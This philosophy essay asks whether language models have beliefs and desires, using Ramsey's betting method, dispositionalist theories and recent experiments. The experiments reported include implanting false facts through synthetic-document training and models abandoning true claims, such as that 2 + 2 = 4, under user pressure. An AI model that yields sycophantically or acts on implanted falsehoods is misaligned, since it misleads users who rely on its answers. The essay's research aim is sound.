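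**The user's instruction** is a more obvious candidate, and "Get me there as fast as you can" suggests minimising time. But users rarely say how many extra minutes they would accept to avoid a small risk of being late. **The aims of the assistant character** could help determine this, because a helpful assistant would consider how much the appointment seems to matter. These aims are probably the best guide to what a chatbot will do in ordinary use, but they still don't put a number on how bad lateness would be, and a different system prompt can replace the character.

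Keith Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, defends a fifth answer, which combines parts of the others. He assumes a "shallow" theory of belief, on which a system has whatever beliefs and desires best predict its behaviour. He asked ChatGPT 3.5 where the novelist Balzac was married, whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, and where a Balzac fan called Sally should go to see the town where he married. The program answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine, and adapted that answer to each question. Frankish thinks we could have predicted these replies only by ascribing to the program the belief that Balzac was married there. On the same grounds, he thinks it has millions of other beliefs.

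He is much less willing to ascribe desires to language models. People inform and warn one another because they are social creatures with needs, and a language model has no needs that informing anyone would meet. We can predict a chess computer's moves by supposing that it wants to play chess, without supposing that it enjoys the game. Similarly, he proposes that a language model wants only to play the "chat game", in which a player receives text and must reply in a way that is informative, truthful, relevant and clear. Instructions can change the rules, for example by asking for fiction. On a rival view, models want to predict the next word, but he finds this useless for predicting their behaviour because we would have to ascribe to them very detailed beliefs about sequences of words.

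If Frankish is right, we can read beliefs off a chatbot's statements because truthfulness is one of the rules of its game. His theory helps less with the travel assistant, since a truthful and relevant reply could recommend either route. It also depends on the fact that chatbots could do little besides talk. He admits that if people only talked, the simplest account might be that they too were just playing the chat game. He credits people with more desires because their talk is connected to so much other behavior. An agent that books the taxi and moves the appointment also does more than talk, though a single desire to carry out instructions might explain that behavior.

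### Ramsey's betting method

In *Truth and Probability*, Frank Ramsey (1926) worked out how to separate belief from desire in people. He wanted to measure how strongly someone believes something, and held that this is a matter of how far she would act on it. He doubted that strength of belief could be the strength of a feeling, because people feel almost nothing about what they take for granted.

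One of his examples is a traveller at a crossroads who thinks he is probably on the right road, and sees someone across the fields whom he could ask. The further he would walk to ask, the less sure he must be. Suppose the wrong road would delay him by 60 minutes, and he would spend at most 6 minutes going to ask. He must then put the chance that he is wrong at 6/60, or one in ten. But this calculation assumes we already know how much he minds each delay.

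The traditional method of measuring a belief's strength was to offer bets and find the worst odds a person would accept. Ramsey thought this basically sound but inexact, because an extra pound matters less to someone who already has many, some people love or hate gambling, and the offer of a bet may itself change a person's opinion. He proposed measuring desires first, using bets whose stakes are whatever the person cares about.

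1. Find a proposition whose truth doesn't matter to her in itself, such as that a coin will land heads. Suppose she prefers a 30-minute journey to a 90-minute one, but doesn't mind whether heads brings the short journey and tails the long one, or the reverse. She then believes to degree 1/2 that it will land heads.
2. Use the coin to measure how much she values other things. If she is indifferent between a certain 60-minute journey and a toss for 30 or 90 minutes, the 60-minute journey is halfway in value between the other two.
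3. Use those values to measure other beliefs. Adjust the options until she is indifferent between a certain outcome A and a gamble that gives B if the bridge is open and C if it is closed. Her degree of belief that it is open is the difference in value between A and C, divided by the difference between B and C.

The second step distinguishes our two travel assistants without mentioning the bridge. The one that only minimises time is indifferent between the certain 60 minutes and the coin toss. The one that counts lateness as 500 extra minutes will take the certain 60, because the toss counts as 310 minutes on average. If each is indifferent between the 50-minute route and the bridge, the third step gives 40/60 as the first assistant's degree of belief that the bridge is open, and 540/560 as the second's. Their degrees of belief that it is closed are therefore 1/3 and 0.036, which match the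 earlier figures.

The method works only on someone whose choices are consistent. If she prefers A to B and B to C, she must prefer A to C. The degree of belief we calculate must not change with the stakes, and her choices must not depend on how we word the options. Her degrees of belief must also obey the laws of probability. Suppose she believes to degree 0.7 that the bridge is open and to degree 0.5 that it is closed. She will pay 70p for a ticket that pays £1 if the bridge is open and 50p for one that pays £1 if the bridge is closed, so she will lose 20p either way. Philosophers now call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

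Ramsey also assumed that people do what they think is most likely to get them what they want. He admitted that psychologists had abandoned this theory, but defended it as a useful approximation, like Newtonian mechanics.

### Preferences measured by forced choice

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models' choices are this orderly. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them by answering only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders, then gave every outcome an average score and a spread, chosen to predict how often a model would pick it over each of the others.

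The scores predicted choices better in larger models. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were cyclic, meaning the model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible results, as Ramsey's method requires. This held even when the question included no probabilities and the model had to supply its own, for events such as "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028". When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option just over 60% of the time.

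Critics object that the two-option format creates some of these preferences. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that GPT-4o ranked nationalities when it had to favour one, but valued all lives equally when it could give a neutral answer. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that 24 models, when allowed to say that they had no preference or that it depended, did so in 48.2% to 100% of questions about their preferences. This matters for Ramsey's method, which relies on finding the point of indifference. In a forced choice, researchers can look for that point by checking whether a model picks each option half the time, but a model that always answers "A" will also do this if each option is listed first half the time.

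Models meet Ramsey's requirement about cycles more easily than his requirement about wording. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) finds that models choosing between risky options rarely produce cycles, but it distinguishes this coherence from being unaffected by economically irrelevant features of the question. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that other studies have found that choices vary with the order of the options, the persona and how the task is presented.

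A more basic question is whether these preferences are desires at all. If they are, they should affect what a model does when its work could bring about an outcome it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models whose choices they could predict with 94.4% accuracy. They asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations as competition entries. The prompt named something that a sponsor would fund if the entry won, and the model had ranked that thing either high or low. Other models then judged pairs of entries without knowing what the sponsor would fund.

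Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Adding a plea for effort to the prompt produced the better entry 76.8% of the time, so the models could do better.

The models may have wanted the outcomes without believing that better writing would bring them about. This is the belief–desire problem again, since a lack of either would explain the result. A further test weakens this explanation. When winning would fund something harmful, the models' entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no sponsor, which suggests that the models did connect the quality of their work with its consequences. However, they may have been reacting only to the harmful content. The results suggest that following instructions and staying in character explain more of a model's behavior than its stated preferences about outcomes do.

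### Tests that don't assume a goal

We can learn something about a model's beliefs before we know what it wants. The travel assistant should pick the sure route more often as it becomes more confident that the bridge is closed, whatever it thinks of lateness.

In their study of medical diagnosis, Yamin and colleagues combined this test with their check on whether a model's decisions reveal more than its stated probabilities. They proved that the two tests together are all one can demand of a model's answers without assuming a particular goal. They had to assume that a model's goals depend only on the decision and the patient's true condition. If goals could also vary with the evidence, we could explain any behaviour by saying that the model's goal was to act that way on that evidence.

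The researchers also checked whether each model's probabilities were consistent with one another. A patient's overall chance of having a disease should equal the average of the chances given each possible value of some further fact, weighted by how likely each value is. The models usually departed from this rule by much more than a simple statistical model did, and those that did well on the decision tests did not always do well here. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measures a similar inconsistency by the risk-free profit a bettor could have made from GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts about shares. The profit was at least 0.1% of the stake on 48 of 100 combinations of share and day, and at least 1% on 6. These profits are small, so Ramsey's method might still give a usable approximation for such a model, as he thought it did for people.

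Another approach looks for beliefs inside the model and tests whether they guide its answers. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B questions that came with a false answer, such as that the capital of France is New York. They measured how easily the true and false answers could each be decoded from a model's internal activity as it reasoned, and treated the difference as the relative strength of two competing beliefs. When they strengthened the internal trace of the answer a model had not chosen, its final probabilities shifted towards that answer in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance.

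The measured quantity influences what the model says, but it is doubtful that this quantity is belief. Attributing the false answer to an encyclopedia rather than an anonymous Reddit post moved the measure towards that answer by 0.18 in Gemma, on a scale from −1 to 1. Telling the model to defer to the user rather than to its own knowledge moved it by 0.49. An encyclopedia entry is evidence about France, but an instruction to defer is not, and is more like a change of goal. The measure may therefore partly track what the model is about to say, whatever its reason for saying it.

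### Whether a model's dispositions are stable enough

If small changes in wording alter what a model does, it may have no beliefs or desires. Simon Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, call this sensitivity to wording potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. They discuss it mainly as a problem for interpretationism, but they regard dispositionalism as a closely related view and define belief and desire as Stalnaker did.

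They are more confident in answering three other sceptical arguments, which concern whether models represent the world at all:

- **Models have only ever met text.** They reply that a capable system can form hypotheses about what produced the text, and that some models now process images too.
- **Models are trained only to predict words.** They reply that representing the world may be the best way to predict words, as it would be with a physics textbook.
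- **Models merely repeat what they have memorised.** They cite a small model trained on the board game Othello. Its training games covered three of the four possible opening moves, and it played equally well after the fourth.

If these replies succeed, they show that models carry information about the world. But a model could carry such information even if its behaviour were too disorganised to show any beliefs or desires.

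Another argument is that a chatbot can't do enough to count as acting. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that much human action now takes place in text, and that someone who did nothing but type all their life could still have beliefs and desires. They also cite experiments with bargaining games, in which GPT-3 made more generous offers after it had played the person receiving them.

Coding agents are stronger evidence, because they break a task into parts, run tests and change their plans when something fails. But Goldstein and Levinstein list three complications. The agents get their goals from users, they often start each session with no memory of the last, and their training, system prompt and instructions may conflict. The first seems the least troubling, since an employee who takes on her manager's goal still acts on her own beliefs. The third is more serious. If an assistant's apparent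 goal changes with the wording of the prompt, we can't hold it fixed while we measure a belief.

They suggest two replies to the charge of instability and leave both open. One is that each conversation contains a different agent with its own beliefs and desires, so the agent playing chess today need not share the interest in poetry that yesterday's agent had. This reply fits the view that the believer is the model under a prompt, but it doesn't help if rewording a question *within* a conversation changes the answer.

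The other reply is that the varied outputs all serve a single goal, such as pleasing the user, and that a model sometimes says what it doesn't believe. This would explain why a model tells one user that the bridge is open and another that it is closed. But the more a model aims to please, the less we can learn from its statements beyond what it thinks people want to hear. Without an independent check on what the model believes, the hypothesis could explain away almost any inconsistency. Goldstein and Levinstein recommend testing whether models' strategies in games persist when the prompt changes, and conclude that the question remains open.

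### Putting the goal in the prompt

An experimenter can try to avoid the problem by telling the travel assistant to minimise average journey time and ignore lateness. If it then picks the 50-minute route, we can conclude that it puts the chance of closure above 1/3 only if we assume that it understood the instruction, adopted that goal and no other, and did the arithmetic correctly. The first assumption is about belief and the second is about desire, so the circularity remains.

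A model told about a reward may not adopt it as a goal. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) had models stake an invented currency on their predictions, but warns that little was done to convince them that the currency mattered. In Jessica's *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a satirical blog post about calling models' probabilities "beliefs", a speaker concedes that a model might not react to a scoring rule in its prompt. Yamin and colleagues tried such a prompt, telling models that their stated probabilities would be scored by a rule that rewards honest reports. The answers of GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 changed about as much as they did when the researchers repeated the original question, while Llama's changed much more. GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 may have had stable beliefs that they were already reporting, or they may have ignored the rule.

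We can test whether the travel assistant has adopted its goal by giving it cases where we state the odds. Suppose the prompt describes a bridge that closes at random on a stated proportion of days. An assistant that is minimising travel time should take the bridge if it closes one day in five and avoid it if it closes one day in two, switching at about one in three. If the assistant does this, and still does it when we reword the question, we have good reason to use the same goal to interpret its choice about a real bridge.

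We can then give the assistant the same choice of routes with a different goal. Suppose it takes the bridge when we tell it to minimise time, but takes the sure route when we tell it to count lateness as 500 extra minutes. Both choices make sense if it believes the chance of closure is between 0.036 and 1/3, and testing penalties between 0 and 500 minutes would narrow that range. If no single probability fits all its choices, either it has no settled belief about the bridge or it is not following the goals we set.

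Giving a model a goal in a prompt can help us find out what it believes, at least under that prompt, even if the goal is not its own. Similarly, a travel agent who doesn't mind being late can plan a journey for a client who does, using the same beliefs about the route that she would use for her own trip. This method does not define belief independently of desire, because we still interpret each choice by what the model is trying to do.

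## The objection that no belief has behaviour of its own

Lewis's method may let a dispositionalist define all of a person's beliefs and desires together without using mental words. Even if it does, the holism objection remains. A belief affects what someone does only in combination with her other attitudes, and almost any belief is compatible with almost any behaviour if those other attitudes are suitable. If the objection succeeds, a dispositionalist can perhaps say what a whole mind is disposed to do, but she can't pick out some of those dispositions as the belief that it will rain.

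### Beliefs that rarely show

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an American homebody who believes there is at least one church in Nice. It is hard to think of anything she would do because of this belief. She would say yes if asked, but only if she wanted to answer truthfully. If she thought the questioner burned down every church he heard of, she would say no. If she thought only a priest in Nice could cure her, she might buy a plane ticket. Each of these actions depends as much on another attitude as on the belief about Nice, and someone without that belief could do any of them for a different reason.

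In other cases the believer has occasions to act but never does. A recently paralysed woman can believe that it is raining without being able to fetch an umbrella. A Muscovite in 1937 can believe that Stalin's purges are morally wrong and take great care to hide it. Hilary Putnam described a more extreme case in "Brains and Behavior" (1963). His "super-spartans" feel pain as intensely as anyone but have trained themselves never to wince or cry out. He then imagined people who go further and will not even admit to knowing what pain is. Putnam was arguing against behaviourism about pain, but we can adapt his case to belief by imagining a city of Muscovites who all believe the purges are wrong and would not reveal it under any circumstances.

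### Excuses, private thoughts and Ohm's law

The paralysed woman is the easiest case, since her paralysis masks dispositions that would show if she recovered. Fear masks the ordinary Muscovite's dispositions in a similar way, because he would probably speak his mind if the political climate changed. A dispositionalist can say that both have the usual dispositions, all else being equal. This reply does not help with the super-spartan Muscovites, who would stay silent in any political climate.

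Liberal dispositionalists have a better reply, because they count private thoughts and feelings. The encyclopedia's Muscovite silently condemns the purges and feels disapproval. These reactions are at least as much a part of his having the belief as the fact that he would speak out in safer times. The same is true of his super-spartan neighbours. Marcus could not give this reply, because her theory counts only dispositions to act.

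Private reactions give a belief more ways to show itself, but they too depend on the believer's other attitudes. A man who thinks the purges are wrong may still be delighted when the police arrest his rival. Another may believe that disloyal thoughts show on the face, and train himself not to have any. The homebody may never think about churches in Nice.

A dispositionalist can instead look for the *difference* that a belief makes. Place's comparison with Ohm's law is useful here, although it did not solve the problem of defining belief. A four-ohm wire can carry any current, depending on the voltage, so no particular current belongs to four ohms. But at any given voltage it carries half as much current as a two-ohm wire. Now compare the homebody with a woman who shares her other attitudes but thinks that Nice has no churches, and suppose both are asked whether it has any. If both want to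 tell the truth, the homebody says yes and the other woman says no. If both want to deceive the questioner, their answers are reversed. This pattern of differences, across many sets of accompanying attitudes, belongs to the belief.

The comparison is an idealisation, because real people never differ in only one attitude. Anyone who thinks a large French city has no churches, for example, must have other odd beliefs about France.

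### Finch and Ewell

If the dispositions that go with a belief depend on a person's other mental states, and no two people have all the same mental states, it may seem that no two people ever share a belief. Curry's *Belief in Character Studies* (2022) explores a version of this problem through two Harper Lee characters who both believe that black people are intellectually inferior to white people. One is Bob Ewell, the villain of *To Kill a Mockingbird*. The other is Atticus Finch, the novel's admired lawyer, whose belief is revealed in *Go Set a Watchman*. Ewell mutters and screams racial slurs. Finch never uses them, trusts his black housekeeper, and teaches his children to respect people of all races, but he also campaigns against integrated schools.

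Curry also gives a more mundane example, in which he tells his readers that he has put a bottle of Soylent, a meal-replacement drink, in his fridge. Marie, who has never heard of Soylent, believes him and can now say yes if asked whether the fridge contains any. Patrick, who lives on it, believes him too. He salivates at the thought of the fridge, can say how many grams of polyunsaturated fat the fridge now contains, and daydreams about sharing a cold bottle with Greg, who delivers his supply.

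The obvious explanation is that Finch and Ewell share one belief, which combines with different values and desires to produce different conduct. Philosophers who think of beliefs as inner causes can accept this explanation. Curry thinks dispositionalists can accept it only in part, for two reasons. First, they would have to claim that Finch is disposed to use slurs and merely lacks the hatred that would trigger the disposition, and by that standard everyone is disposed to do everything they are capable of. Second, they think attitudes consist of overlapping dispositions. Finch's readiness to fight integration is part of both his belief about race and his desire for segregated schools, so if Ewell's desires differ from his, their beliefs will usually differ too.

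By Curry's rough test, someone has a disposition he never shows if showing it would be in character. Finch has never scolded his daughter for dating a black man, but *Watchman* makes clear that he would. His character would have to change for him to start using slurs. The test gives the right result for the ordinary Muscovite, who could speak out in safer times without a change of character. The super-spartans' silence is part of their character, so the test implies that they have no disposition to speak. That leaves only their private thoughts as evidence of what they believe.

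### Overlap in place of identity

Curry concludes that Finch and Ewell share a belief and have distinct beliefs. Both fit the general model, or stereotype, that people use for anyone who believes in racial inferiority. Only Finch fits a more detailed model of Finch's way of believing it, which includes elaborate politeness and leaves out slurs. In the same way, crimson and scarlet are both red but are different colours. Which model we should use depends on what we want to know. If we only want to separate believers in God from atheists, we can group Averroes and Spinoza together, though we learn little about either man's religion by doing so.

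Two people whose dispositions differ can still share a belief if those dispositions overlap enough. This can cause a problem, because Ann's dispositions may overlap with Bob's, and Bob's with Carol's, while Ann and Carol have almost none in common. The general model avoids the problem because we compare each person with the model rather than with other people.

Curry's detailed models are less convincing as accounts of what a belief consists in. He counts Patrick's daydreams about Greg as part of Patrick's belief that there is Soylent in the fridge. This implies that Patrick would lose part of that belief if he fell out with Greg, even though he would be just as sure that the Soylent was there. It seems better to say that the belief causes the daydreams. As Curry points out, dispositionalists cannot always draw a sharp line between a belief and the attitudes around it, but they can still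 recognise clear cases on either side.

### Whether a model's beliefs have companions

The objection is that people's beliefs are too entangled for any one of them to have behaviour of its own. Language models raise the opposite worry, that an apparent belief may be unconnected to anything else. For example, a model might learn to give a more northerly location for a mountain but still give the old distance from the mountain to the north coast.

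Part of Smolin and Wilder's experiment resembles the Ohm's law comparison, because they varied a language model's goals and checked whether its belief contributed steadily to its decisions. They described the goals in three ways: as a probability above which the model should act, as how much worse one kind of error is than the other, or as a bet. For example, a bet that wins two points if an event happens and loses one if it doesn't is worth taking when the event's probability is above one in three. They fitted their statistical model to decisions under two of these descriptions and used it to predict decisions under the third. They did the same with three subject areas.

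For the most capable language models, these predictions accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation in decisions. Allowing two hidden numbers per case instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. So in these models, something that behaves like a single degree of belief affects decisions in much the same way when the stated goal changes.

This experiment tests the connection between a belief and decisions that depend directly on it, but provides less evidence about how beliefs are connected to one another. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (2026) used multiple-choice questions on which every option was correct, so a model could not fail by choosing a wrong answer. Increasing a model's size did not by itself make it more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics improved consistency but also led to more logical errors.

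### Facts that run one way

In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported a gap in models' knowledge, which they called the reversal curse. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) gives the example of a model that learns in training that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer. Such a model often cannot name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

A fair test of whether a model can reverse a statement must use a reversal that follows from the original. "Alice's husband is Bob" implies "Bob's wife is Alice", but "a whale is a mammal" does not imply "a mammal is a whale". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that simply swapping the two terms may test for reversals that a model should not make.

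The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) still treats the problem as a representative failure. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington directed a film called "A Journey through Time". The training data included many of the facts in both directions, so the models could learn that the relations were reversible, but it included the test facts in only one. After ordinary training to predict the next token, the models answered almost none of the reversed questions correctly.

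The researchers then hid parts of each sentence and trained the models to fill them in. On the facts about invented celebrities, this raised accuracy to 86.4% for one type of model and 45% for another. But if they never hid the name that the reversed question asked for, accuracy fell back to 0%. The models needed practice at producing that name from the rest of the sentence, so they had not learned to reverse facts in general. Measurements of their internal activity suggested that they stored the two directions separately. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a different training method to raise a model's success on reversed facts from near zero to 50%.

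These experiments used small models, with at most about four billion parameters. Text about well-known facts usually states them in both directions, so the curse probably matters most for obscure ones. The curse also concerns what a model learns in training, and Coda-Forno and colleagues note that models use information in a prompt much more flexibly. The trained model may therefore lack a connection that the model under a prompt has once a user mentions the fact.

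### Facts that researchers implant

Another way to test connections is to change one fact in a model and see what else changes. If an edit makes the model treat a man as a film star's son, for example, the model should also treat him as the brother of the star's daughter. In 2023, Roi Cohen and colleagues called such consequences "ripple effects" and found that the editing methods of the time mostly failed to produce them.

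Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, went further by asking how deeply a model believes an implanted fact. They implanted 24 false claims, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. The claims ranged from plausible news to the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, when in fact it weakens with the square. The researchers compared three methods:

- **Prompting.** They wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each claim and used the most effective one.
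- **Direct editing.** They altered the parts of the network associated with the subject of the claim.
- **Synthetic documents.** They trained the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbooks and other documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

The researchers had to deal with holism before they could begin. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, a year on Earth might be a different length, or some other mechanism might keep it the same, and the claim about gravity does not settle which. For each claim, they therefore wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, and implanted the whole description so that it would supply the related beliefs as well.

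One false claim was that cakes should bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To see whether a model drew consequences from it, the researchers asked for code for a smart oven, for the safety rules in a commercial bakery, and for an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. Prompting and synthetic documents led models to rely on most of the false claims in tasks like these, but direct editing mostly did not. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth. The researchers left out answers that were too ambiguous to judge, so the scores may make the models' views look more definite than they were.

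Prompting and synthetic documents had different effects once the researchers challenged the models. They told a model that it had been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, or had a second model argue with it for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the false claim. Models trained on synthetic documents usually kept it, and some tried to convert their opponent. In a similar experiment with another model, up to about 1,200 tokens of extra reasoning made little difference. The prompted models resemble the defence lawyer who merely accepts that her client is innocent, while the trained models look much more like believers. (Probes of the models' internal activity gave a more mixed picture.)

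The models adopted the most absurd claims less fully. One model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. This is worse than a missing connection, because the model's dispositions conflict.

### Beliefs that much else depends on

The philosopher W. V. Quine compared a person's beliefs to a web, in which some can change with little effect on the rest, while others support so many beliefs that giving them up would require changes throughout the web. Counting and measuring, for instance, depend on 2 + 2 being 4. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, reasoned that a model with such a belief should give up something it conceded a few minutes earlier in the conversation before giving up that belief.

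The researchers tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026. The user claimed that the Earth is flat, that the Moon landings were fake, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, that evolution is false, or that 2 + 2 = 5. After the model rejected the claim, the user tried twenty times to change its answer, without offering any evidence for the claim. Some attempts appealed to friendship and trust. Others argued that a model trained on text has no real knowledge and cannot be sure of anything. The researchers ran each conversation five times and counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the falsehood or suspended judgment even once.

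Sokol and colleagues report in the main paper that every model eventually gave way. The 2025 models typically did so within three to eight turns, and one from DeepSeek said the Earth was flat after the user asked it to be vulnerable. Several newer models resisted the appeals to friendship but yielded to arguments about whether they could know anything. It is unclear how much the newer models improved, because the supplementary notes describe Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 as resisting in all five areas, which is hard to reconcile with the main paper.

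The results are weaker evidence against core beliefs than they may seem. A model counts as giving way if it lapses even once in five runs, and suspending judgment counts as much as endorsing a falsehood. Sokol and colleagues did not test people, who also placate friends by saying things they don't believe. They also did not test less central facts, so a model may still give way less often on arithmetic than on trivia.

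We also need to know what else changes when a model is argued into agreeing with a false claim. After GPT-4o agreed that the Earth was flat, it explained that ships recede into the distance without dipping below the horizon, so it drew consequences from its new claim. It could have been telling a story, although the researchers tried to exclude openly hypothetical answers. A task unrelated to the argument would be a better test. Suppose a model concedes that 2 + 2 = 5, and the user then asks it to divide a restaurant bill. If it divides the bill correctly, it is still relying on ordinary arithmetic, and little has changed except what it says about 2 + 2.

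### No belief or fewer beliefs

A state with no connections at all is not a belief. Stephen Stich illustrated this in 1983 with the case of Mrs T, an elderly woman who was losing her memory. When asked what had happened to President McKinley, she answered that he was assassinated, but she could not say whether he was dead or what an assassination was. Most people hesitate to say that she still believed McKinley was assassinated, though she said the right words every time. A model that repeats an edited fact but infers nothing from it is in much the same position.

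Most gaps in models are smaller than this. The model that cannot name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son may still use the fact that she is Tom Cruise's mother whenever a question starts with Cruise. People have one-way knowledge too. Many who know the alphabet have to recite part of it to find out which letter comes before Q. When a model has a gap of this kind, it is more accurate to credit it with a narrower belief than with none.

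A missing connection in one area does not show that connections are missing everywhere. A model that is unreliable about the periodic table can be reliable about capital cities, and Schwitzgebel describes the practical problem as finding where a model's beliefs* end and its "wobbly responding" begins. He adds that people are far from consistent, so we should not demand too much of machines. Patchy connections therefore usually show only that a model has fewer beliefs than its fluent answers suggest.

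A critic may reply that even the good connections are fake if the model learned each of them separately, as the small models seem to have learned the two directions of a fact. To a dispositionalist, separate storage matters only if it affects what the model would do, which it could when a fact changes. Suppose a developer trains a model on the claim that Daphne Barrington directed a different film, using only sentences that begin with her name. If the model now names the new film when asked about Barrington, but still names Barrington when asked who directed the old one, it had two narrow beliefs that happened to agree, and the developer has changed only one of them.

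## The objection that the standard for belief is vague

A dispositionalist who can say which dispositions go with a belief still has to say how many of them a believer needs. On Schwitzgebel's theory, a believer matches the stereotype "to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects". Critics find this too vague because it doesn't specify how close the match must be or how much each disposition counts, such as how much wary skating counts compared with saying that the ice is thin.

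Rowbottom (2007), in *«In-Between Believing» and Degrees of Belief*, adds that it is unclear how to measure the proportion of a stereotype that someone matches if the list of dispositions is endless. Even with a finite list, counting can mislead. Rowbottom divides Ryle's description of someone who believes the ice is thin into nine dispositions and imagines a man with five of them. The man tells himself that the ice is thin, draws conclusions from this, skates warily, shudders and pictures disasters. But he doesn't tell anyone else, agree with people who say it is thin, contradict people who deny it, or warn other skaters. He has barely half the dispositions, but he is probably a nasty prankster who is sure the ice is thin and hopes to see someone fall through. Schwitzgebel can excuse the four missing dispositions because the man's wish explains why they are missing, but deciding what to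 excuse also takes judgment.

### Konstantin and Juliet

Schwitzgebel accepts that his standard is vague and thinks it should be. *In-Between Believing* (2001) argues that it is often not quite right to say that a person believes something and not quite right to deny it. One of its examples is Konstantin, who lived across the hall during Schwitzgebel's first year at university. Schwitzgebel fully believed then that this was the man's name, but by eighty he will have forgotten him altogether. At some ages in between, he will be able to recall the name with effort, or pick it out of a list, or correct someone who gets it slightly wrong. It would be odd to say that the belief vanishes at one particular moment.

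Juliet, another of his characters, is a white, politically liberal professor. In one version of the story, she rails against conventional standards of beauty and sincerely says that all races are equally beautiful, but tests show that she responds more favourably to images of conventional white beauty. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel likewise concludes that people who sincerely say that all races are equally intelligent, but act as if their own were superior, are in between believing and not believing what they say.

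### Sixty per cent confidence

Being in between believing and not believing something is different from being unsure of it. Someone who is 60% confident that a candidate will win an election will say "probably" to whoever asks, and will hesitate to bet much on it. Schwitzgebel contrasts this with the case of Geraldine, whose teenage son smokes marijuana. Over lunch with a friend, she sincerely denies that he does. When he slouches home at two in the morning with bloodshot eyes, she is afraid and sees through his denials. She is confident at lunch that he doesn't smoke, and confident that night that he does. Forgetting is similar. When Schwitzgebel was gradually forgetting the telephone number of his last flat in Berkeley, he was very confident of it or had no idea, depending on the prompt.

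Someone with low confidence also matches the stereotype less well, because she asserts the proposition less readily and is less surprised if it turns out false. Schwitzgebel therefore treats low confidence as one of several ways to be in between believing and not believing.

Rowbottom replies that a degree of belief can depend on context. Geraldine's might be close to 0 at lunch and close to 1 at two in the morning, and being in between might just mean having a degree of belief that changes easily. This describes Geraldine quite well. But to say what she believes while she is busy at work, we would have to describe how her confidence changes from one setting to another, and that is much the kind of description Schwitzgebel recommends. The reply works less well for Juliet, because her words and her reactions can conflict at the same moment. Rowbottom could say that her reactions are feelings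 and do not measure belief, but that would give more weight to her words or her bets, and the theory of degrees of belief does not by itself justify that choice.

Rowbottom also objects that Schwitzgebel would always have failed to recall Konstantin's name in some situations, such as when blind drunk, so every belief would seem to be in between. Schwitzgebel can answer that drunkenness only masks the disposition to recall the name, since he can recall it again once sober, whereas his forgetting over forty years is not temporary in this way.

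### Vagueness in personality traits

Schwitzgebel defends the vagueness of belief by comparing it with the vagueness of personality traits. Suppose a man loses his temper over trivial things but forgives everyone within a minute. He fits one part of the stereotype of a hot-tempered person but not another. We can describe him completely without deciding whether he is hot-tempered, and few people would conclude that the word is useless.

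The vagueness can even be an advantage, because it lets people adapt the word "believe" to what they want to know. Ellen, a student of Spanish, readily agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, yet she correctly treats "anarquista" as masculine when the anarchist is a man. We can say that she believes the rule if we want to know which side she would take in an argument about grammar, but saying so would mislead us if we want to know whether she will get genders wrong when she speaks Spanish.

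The theory still rules out some verdicts, since someone with all the dispositions in a stereotype always counts as believing and someone with none of them never does. Schwitzgebel admits that stereotypes would have little purpose if people like Ellen and Geraldine were the norm. His defence therefore depends on mixed cases being fairly uncommon, which is an empirical claim that might be true of people but not of machines.

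### Moore and Botterill's reply

Schwitzgebel first presented in-between cases as a reason to prefer his theory to representationalism. If believing something requires an inner representation of it, a person seems either to have the representation or to lack it. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue that representationalists can explain these cases too, and can explain them better because they can show that different cases have different causes.

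- **Konstantin's name** is still in memory but has become hard to retrieve. The fact that a list of names can bring it back shows that it was there all along.
- **Antonio**, who feels sure of a higher power in church but doesn't defend religion in debates, has conflicting beliefs, and his surroundings determine which one takes effect.
- **Ben** reads in an email that a bridge on his way to work is closed. He tells his wife and plans another route, but next morning he sets off groggily towards the bridge. Either an old belief that the bridge is open still guides his driving, or he fails to retrieve the new one and falls back on habit.
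- **Juliet** believes that all races are equally beautiful. She also has information, at a level her consciousness cannot reach, that affects her bodily responses.

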